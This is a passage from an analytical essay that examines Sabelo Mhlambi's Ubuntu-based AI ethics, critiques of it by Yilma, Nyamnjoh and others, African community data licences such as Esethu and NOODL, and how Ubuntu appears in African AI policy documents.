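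Mhlambi also wants economic rights alongside civil ones. Speaking of South Africa, he said in his seminar that any human rights framework is incomplete without economic freedom. All adult South Africans have had the vote since 1994, and their constitution promises access to housing, health care and water within the state's available resources, but the country remains extremely unequal. Similarly, a ban on biased credit scoring would protect people who are able to borrow but do little for someone with no income to repay a loan.

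Duties also carry a risk, because a government could claim that citizens who neglect them have forfeited their rights. Mhlambi's framework avoids this risk only if people have rights without having to earn them. This is another reason to separate dignity from the kind of personhood that people can lose.

### Relational autonomy

In their 2023 article, Mhlambi and Tiribelli want AI ethics to rebuild the principle of autonomy, drawing on both moral philosophy and Ubuntu. Autonomy is a central protection against harm in many AI ethics frameworks, where it usually means an individual's rational self-determination. Under that definition, a system respects autonomy if it informs people and leaves them free to choose. Mhlambi and Tiribelli hold that the capacity to choose depends on social relations, which would mean that a system can damage autonomy without deceiving or forcing anyone.

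Suppose a careers website learns from past records and shows girls in a poor district mainly courses in cleaning and care work. Any girl can ignore the suggestions and search for engineering, so on the individual view the site has respected her autonomy. On the relational view, the site may well have damaged her autonomy, because she, her teachers and her friends gradually come to expect less of her. The designers would have to track how the site affects girls' ambitions over several years to detect this, because checking that users clicked "I agree" would not reveal it.

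The relational view explains this case better, but it can invite paternalism. If bad relations have shaped a woman's wishes, an official may claim to know what she would really want. Using relational autonomy as a reason to give people more options and let them choose is safer. Used this way, it adds conditions to individual autonomy without replacing it.

Tiribelli (2026) extends the argument beyond autonomy in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, claiming that initiatives presented as "for people" miss harms to Indigenous peoples and their identities because they rely mainly on Western ideas of what a person is.

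### When harmony conflicts with dignity

A community can restrict someone's choices as badly as a company can, and an ethic that gives so much weight to relationships might permit this. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* suggests extending to AI a rule from clinical ethics that permits breaching an ethical principle if the breach is more likely than not to enhance communal relationships. Suppose a clinic's software records that a woman has HIV, and her husband's family suspects it. If telling them had a 51 per cent chance of bringing the family closer, the rule, read by itself, would justify telling them.

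Decisions by consensus carry a similar risk. A contribution to the Africa Knows conference describes consensus as preferable to representative democracy under Ubuntu. Consensus lets everyone be heard, but a dissenter has to keep objecting in front of relatives and perhaps an employer. A secret ballot would protect her.

Mhlambi can answer that dignity is one of his three pillars, and that a community which exposes the woman has violated it. Metz's version of Ubuntu supports this answer, because people hardly have a friendly relationship with those who frightened them into agreeing. But Oyowe argues that individual rights cannot rest on a theory that treats communal harmony as the most fundamental value. He adds that if Metz gives freedom a value of its own, his principle is no longer clearly communitarian.

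Mhlambi faces the same choice. Calling the pillars interdependent does not settle what the clinic should do when harmony and dignity conflict. He would do best to put dignity first and accept that his framework resembles ordinary human rights on this point. It would still differ from them on solidarity and participation, which account for most of his demands.

South African law suggests a similar limit. Kroeze (2020) examined an attempt by fellow legal scholars Radebe and Phooko to turn ubuntu into legal rules. Kroeze found that some of the rules were moral ones that courts could not enforce, and others were already law. The rest were arguably unconstitutional or unsuitable for an open and democratic society. A parliament could enact Mhlambi's demand that a lender consult residents before using their data, but it could hardly make his demand that the lender be a good neighbour into law.

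### Who speaks for the community

Someone has to speak for the residents when the lender asks what they want. According to the University of Cape Town, Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025) warn in *Sustainable AI Meets Feminist African Ethics* that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu may reproduce marginalisation. This might happen with data. A company that wants a village's health records will probably approach the chief and the elders. If most of them are men, they may hand over the women's maternity records without asking any women, and the company will report that the community agreed.

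South Africa's Constitutional Court has dealt with this problem in customary law. In the Bhe case of 2004, a rule of male inheritance would have given a dead man's home to his father and nothing to his two daughters. The court struck down the rule and observed that official versions of custom can differ from the custom people live by. In the Shilubana case of 2008, it upheld a community's decision to change its own custom so that a woman could become its leader. Ubuntu's defenders can take some encouragement from the second case, because the community corrected itself.

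They can also point out that "umuntu" means a person of either sex, so the maxim does not rank men above women. They can add that Mhlambi wants the most disenfranchised people involved from the start, and in many communities these would include women. Relational autonomy owes much to feminist philosophers, who used it to criticise families as well as governments. *Reading Feminist AI From the Global South*, a commentary on Mensah's article and two others, emphasises how people do the work and who is accountable for it. In the village, the company could meet the women separately, hold a secret vote, and let anyone withdraw her own records whatever the majority decides.

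Somebody would still have to choose whom to invite. A company that selects "the most disenfranchised" itself will be tempted to pick people likely to agree with it, and a chief may do the same. Communities also overlap. A nurse in Johannesburg may belong to her parents' village, a church, a trade union and the millions of isiZulu speakers, and these groups may want different things done with her data.

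Masakhane has the same difficulty. Its members build tools for people who speak their languages, but those speakers never elected them. That matters little while the group is giving away a translation program, but if a company offered to buy its recordings, the members would need permission from many people who have never heard of them.

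## Whether Ubuntu is precise enough to govern AI

A company that wanted to buy Masakhane's recordings would ask what Ubuntu requires of a buyer, in terms definite enough for a contract. Kinfe Yilma of the University of Leeds, writing in *Ethics of AI in Africa* (2025), doubts that anyone can say. He accepts that engineers can build values into technology, as they have in health care, but he thinks they need values with clear content. He finds the maxim that a person is a person through others too general to guide a developer, and he considers breaking Ubuntu down into solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus too generic as well.

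### General ideas and definite rules

Fairness and human dignity are as general as ubuntu. In the dispute over COMPAS, both sides appealed to fairness but measured it differently, and nobody concluded that courts should abandon it. People usually make such ideas precise by deciding cases. South Africa's Constitutional Court did this with ubuntu when the city of Port Elizabeth wanted to evict 68 people from private land. The court called ubuntu "part of the deep cultural heritage of the majority of the population" (quoted in Gade 2013, *Ubuntu and Restorative Justice*). It refused the eviction, partly because the city had made no serious attempt to reach an agreement with the occupiers. A statute already required judges to do what was just and equitable, so ubuntu did not settle the case alone. Still, the ruling gave officials a practical instruction to talk to people before trying to evict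 them.

AI governance has no comparable body of decisions about Ubuntu. Yilma is right that this leaves developers with little guidance today, but others could still build such a body of decisions.

Anye Nyamnjoh makes a different complaint in the essay that the University of Cape Town republished. Writers on AI ethics often describe a harm such as bias, introduce Ubuntu as a contrast to individualism, and then praise care and solidarity without showing how Ubuntu changes the analysis. One way to check for this is to remove Ubuntu from an argument and see whether the conclusion still follows. Most of what Mhlambi says about biased scoring would still hold, but his demand that a bank consider people who never applied for a loan would be much harder to justify.

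Nyamnjoh makes exceptions for the relational case for collective oversight of data, the feminist criticism of patriarchal readings, and environmental ethics. On the environment, Mensah and van Wynsberghe treat damage to nature as a break in an order that includes ancestors, deities and future generations. On this view, a company that dumped electronic waste beside a village would presumably still have something to put right after paying compensation. But Nyamnjoh says their argument lacks procedural detail.

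An article in Stuff, a South African technology publication, offers another possible exception. It calls the unequal access to human beings that ITWeb described "relational apartheid". Suppose a bank's chatbot answers poor customers faster and more accurately than its staff did. Those customers are better off by an ordinary measure of service. Ubuntu gives a reason to count the missing human contact as a loss, and a bank that accepted that reason might keep a branch open.

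In *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022) propose keeping the principles on which international guidelines already agree, such as transparency and privacy, and using Ubuntu to put them into practice. In their view, Ubuntu supplies the virtues people need, the procedures they should follow and the results they should seek. For example, those who write the rules should explicitly ask Africans how and on what terms they want to be included. But the guidelines differ mainly over how to interpret and implement the principles, so Gwagwa and colleagues use Ubuntu where precision matters most. They concede that questions remain about how to apply it, including whether it should replace existing values or reinforce them.

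Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* builds on their work and comes closer to something an official could check. It examines whether countries with unequal starting points can adopt AI on terms that build long-term capability without deepening dependency. An official could check whether a contract for a government chatbot provides training for local engineers, and whether the government could later change suppliers without starting again.

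### A company that wants speech recordings

Suppose a Californian company wants 1,000 hours of isiXhosa speech to build a transcription service. If it relies on consent, South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act requires each speaker's agreement to be voluntary, specific and informed, and lets the speaker withdraw it. The company explains its purpose, pays for the session and keeps a signed form. The law also has rules about security and sending data abroad, but the company could follow them all without meeting anyone except the people it records.

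Under Mhlambi's principles, the company would have to ask isiXhosa speakers whether they want the service before designing it. The community would own the recordings and license them. It could then forbid uses such as transcribing tapped phone calls, which might harm people who contributed no recordings. The company would also have to consider typists whose work the service might replace, and return some of the benefit, perhaps by training local engineers or charging less in the Eastern Cape.

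An outsider could check whether the company had done these things, so Yilma goes too far if he means that Ubuntu gives a developer no guidance. But it gives little guidance about authority and money. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) reports that South Africa has about 8 million native speakers of isiXhosa and 11 million second-language speakers. Mhlambi's principles do not settle which of them must agree, by what majority, or at what price. They also leave unclear what should happen if the community withdraws its licence after the company has trained a model, since the model would still work if the company deleted the recordings.

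### Community data licences

Rajab and colleagues answered some of these questions when they developed the Esethu licence. It lets anyone use a dataset for research if they credit the source and share their adaptations on the same terms. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, though African companies do not pay the fee. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere and its largest shareholding is African. All commercial proceeds must go towards producing more data in isiXhosa or other African languages.

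The first dataset under the licence contains ten hours of isiXhosa read aloud by eight paid speakers. Rajab and colleagues further trained an existing speech-recognition model on it, reducing the share of words the model got wrong from 35.6 to 31.0 per cent. The test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people, but the result suggests that even a small collection has some commercial value.

Their financial forecast is less convincing. They project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 to 893 hours in a year, with monthly income starting at 1 per cent of the original production cost and growing by 20 per cent each quarter. At the original cost per hour, that income would pay for fewer than two extra hours, so they must be assuming far more customers or far cheaper recording. The licence also gives voice contributors no vote, since the curators remain the dataset's stewards.

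The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, was one of the models for Esethu. In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) explain that they developed it with other researchers in 2024 because ordinary open licences give a global technology company and a small African laboratory the same rights, although only the company has the computers to exploit them quickly. NOODL lets both use the data, but users outside Africa and the developing world must also give something back, such as money, access to computers or a share in the work.

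Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, describes how this worked for a collection of recordings in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. People involved in creating the dataset attended workshops on how to share it and chose NOODL themselves. The page that offers the recordings, Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam*, also lists confirmed informed consent. The project therefore combined individual consent with a collective decision. That is close to what Mhlambi wants, although workshop participants are a tiny part of a language community.

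Tarkowski also finds gaps in the licence. Its drafters expect communities to decide what foreign users should give back, but the text does not require this. It gives few details about benefit-sharing, and in April 2026 it still classed China, which has some of the largest AI companies, as a developing country. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use, whereas Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell products based on the data only outside Africa and the developing world. If they are right, a start-up in Kisumu could not sell a Dholuo transcription app to local Dholuo speakers.

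Okorie and Omino admit that owners may be unable to trace people who break the licence, and they want governments to set a standard for all AI developers. Few datasets have been released under the licence so far. Tarkowski counted only the Dholuo collection, but Mozilla Data Collective's *Bulu-TTS-Dataset 1.0* (2026) offers recordings of Bulu, a language of Cameroon, under the same terms. Those recordings come from a single male speaker rather than a community.

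Neither Rajab and colleagues nor Okorie and Omino list Mhlambi among their references. Esethu's other model was a Māori licence. Okorie and Omino argue from a 2022 judgment in which South Africa's Constitutional Court held that copyright law must not treat blind readers as if they had the same access to books as everyone else. The licences show that some of Mhlambi's demands are workable, but also that people can reach similar demands from a principle of equality, so a lawyer could defend them without appealing to Ubuntu.

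### Southern African or African

Another objection is that Ubuntu belongs to one region. Yilma points out that Africa has 55 countries with very different cultures, and that philosophers who write about African ethics usually leave out the north of the continent. This criticism largely doesn't apply to Mhlambi, since Yilma cites his 2020 paper as acknowledging that Ubuntu is mainly a southern African idea. It applies better to Gwagwa and colleagues, who hold that Ubuntu informs most African subcultures and present it as a universal African value.

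A supporter can answer that related ideas exist elsewhere, and Yilma refers to studies that find them in Ghana, Benin and Rwanda. Yilma also discusses Metz, who treats an idea as more or less African depending on how far it draws on features prominent in sub-Saharan thought. These points make Ubuntu a reasonable African contribution to a global debate, but they don't entitle anyone to impose it on Egyptians in the name of African values. Doing so would repeat the fault that Mhlambi finds in Western ethics.

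The idea has also changed a good deal. Gade traced the word in writing back to 1846 and found that authors before 1950 always seemed to define ubuntu as a human quality. Some later authors called it a philosophy, an ethic or a worldview. His findings indicate that writers first used the proverb "umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu" to explain ubuntu in the 1990s. The proverb may be much older, but the pairing Mhlambi uses is fairly recent. That need not count against it, since human rights also took their modern form in the twentieth century.

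Gade's interviews with black South Africans about who counts as a person are more troubling for Mhlambi. Some interviewees included every human being. Others included only black people, only those whom a community had incorporated, or only those who behaved well. An AI regulator could not simply adopt the Ubuntu view of personhood, because people who value Ubuntu disagree about it. The regulator would have to choose the inclusive reading and defend that choice.

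Yilma also doubts that people still live by Ubuntu. He cites attacks on African migrants in South Africa, and the philosophers Matolino and Kwindingwi, who argue that industry and modern life have displaced the setting in which Ubuntu made sense. The drafters of South Africa's final constitution left out the word, which had appeared in the interim one. Yet judges kept using it, and people often fail to live up to values they sincerely hold. Still, the violence shows that Ubuntu does not reliably restrain South Africans, so a government would be unwise to expect companies to follow it without inspections and penalties.

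### The Truth and Reconciliation Commission

The Berkman Klein Center reports that Mhlambi discussed historical uses of Ubuntu in his May 2020 interview. The best-known possible example is South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which heard testimony about apartheid-era crimes and could grant amnesty to perpetrators who met certain conditions. Supporters present it as proof that Ubuntu can guide a whole country. If they are right, it is hard to argue that Ubuntu is too vague to guide a software company.

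The legal record gives them good initial support. The 1993 interim constitution, which provided for amnesty, included the phrase "a need for ubuntu but not for victimization", and the 1995 law that created the commission repeated it. Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who chaired the commission, described its work as restorative justice and explained this as a tenet of ubuntu, according to a seminar notice from HUMA, a humanities institute at the University of Cape Town.

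Gade's research complicates this account. He found the term "restorative justice" in the transcripts of only three public hearings, and suggests that the commission first paid it serious attention after April 1997, when a law-reform body published a paper on the subject. If so, Tutu's description was partly an interpretation after the fact. Yilma goes further and cites Gade for the view that Ubuntu played no significant role. According to the publisher's more cautious synopsis of Gade's *A Discourse on African Philosophy*, some former commissioners and committee members question Ubuntu's importance. But at least one commissioner, Dumisa Ntsebeza, who led the investigations, spoke warmly of it, telling Gade that ubuntu means "you can't give up on human beings".

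How often people said "restorative justice" is a poor measure of Ubuntu's influence, because a witness could act on the idea without using either term. Krog argues in *This thing called reconciliation…* that important analysts took too little account of Ubuntu and so found parts of the commission's process incoherent. Mbebe (2025) is harsher, arguing in *Ubuntu Does Not Require Forgiveness* that the commission used Ubuntu to press victims to forgive. They disagree about the merits of the appeal to Ubuntu, but both think it made a difference.

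Mbebe's criticism is the most serious one for Mhlambi. Amnesty prevented victims from suing as well as prosecutors from bringing charges, and the family of Steve Biko, an activist who died in police custody, challenged it in court and lost. A company whose software wrongly cut off people's welfare payments could similarly ask them to accept an apology for the sake of harmony. Mhlambi's support for restorative justice should include the condition that victims may refuse to forgive and still receive compensation.

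### Ubuntu in AI policy

Yilma searched the five national AI strategies he could find in English, along with several continent-wide initiatives, for distinctively African ethical ideas.

| Document | Approach to ethics | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius (2018) | Calls for a code of ethics but proposes none | Absent |
| Egypt (2019, with a charter in 2023) | Five principles common in Western guidelines | Absent |
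| Smart Africa blueprint (2021) | Advises governments to include ethics | Absent |
| Ghana (2022) | Plans to circulate international guidelines | Absent |
| Benin (2023) | Lists values such as peace and solidarity | Indirect, in Yilma's view |
| Rwanda (2023) | Promises practical guidelines | Absent |
| African Union strategy (2024) | Plans guidelines suited to Africa | Named |

The blueprint is striking because South Africa led the work on it. Yilma suspects that some of the omissions arose because government ministries wrote most of the national strategies and may have included few ethics specialists.

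Even the evidence from Benin is doubtful. Under its strategy, AI should take account of "people, the planet, prosperity, peace" and other values, including solidarity. Yilma connects several of these with Ubuntu, but people, planet, prosperity and peace are also four of the five headings in the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. The drafters more likely took them from there than from Ubuntu.

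Yilma, however, understates his own evidence on the African Union. He concludes that, apart from Benin's, no national or continental initiative refers to Ubuntu or implies it. Yet he quotes the union's 2024 strategy as saying that future guidelines should respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". He is right that this gives developers no practical guidance. Mhlambi would also reject this version of Ubuntu, because he places Ubuntu between individualism and communism. A government could cite the strategy's wording to justify taking citizens' health records without their consent.

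Yilma's sample also includes no country on the southern African mainland, where Ubuntu would be most likely to appear. South Africa's government published a national AI policy framework in August 2024, and Kenya launched a strategy in March 2025. Neither is among the five, so his result cannot show how governments in Ubuntu's home region treat it, or whether strategies from 2025 and 2026 have followed the African Union in naming it.

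Ubuntu has had more success in international documents, at least as a word or an inspiration. In 2021 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of AI that includes the value of "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". According to Yilma, 46 African states have endorsed it. The text does not mention Ubuntu, but Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who helped to draft it, has written that the clause was meant to include Ubuntu as well as Eastern philosophies such as Buddhism and Taoism. Her account is good evidence that Ubuntu influenced the drafting, though it doesn't show that Mhlambi did. The clause was also bound to be general because it had to express several philosophies.

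The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, named Ubuntu in Resolution 473, also from 2021. The commission asked states to seriously consider African values when they write rules for AI. It described Ubuntu as the shared humanity that connects people, and listed it beside a "communitarian ethos" and freedom from domination and discrimination. Yilma objects that Ubuntu is itself communitarian and that bans on discrimination are not specifically African. The second point matters less than he suggests, because a rule against discrimination protects people equally well whether or not it is specifically African.

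The commission also promised a study that would lead to guidelines and norms. Its draft, published for comment in April 2025, again praises Ubuntu and says the first step is to identify which values AI systems should embody. It leaves that step to African states and "African stakeholders". Yilma notes that this wording may exclude the foreign companies that build most of the systems.
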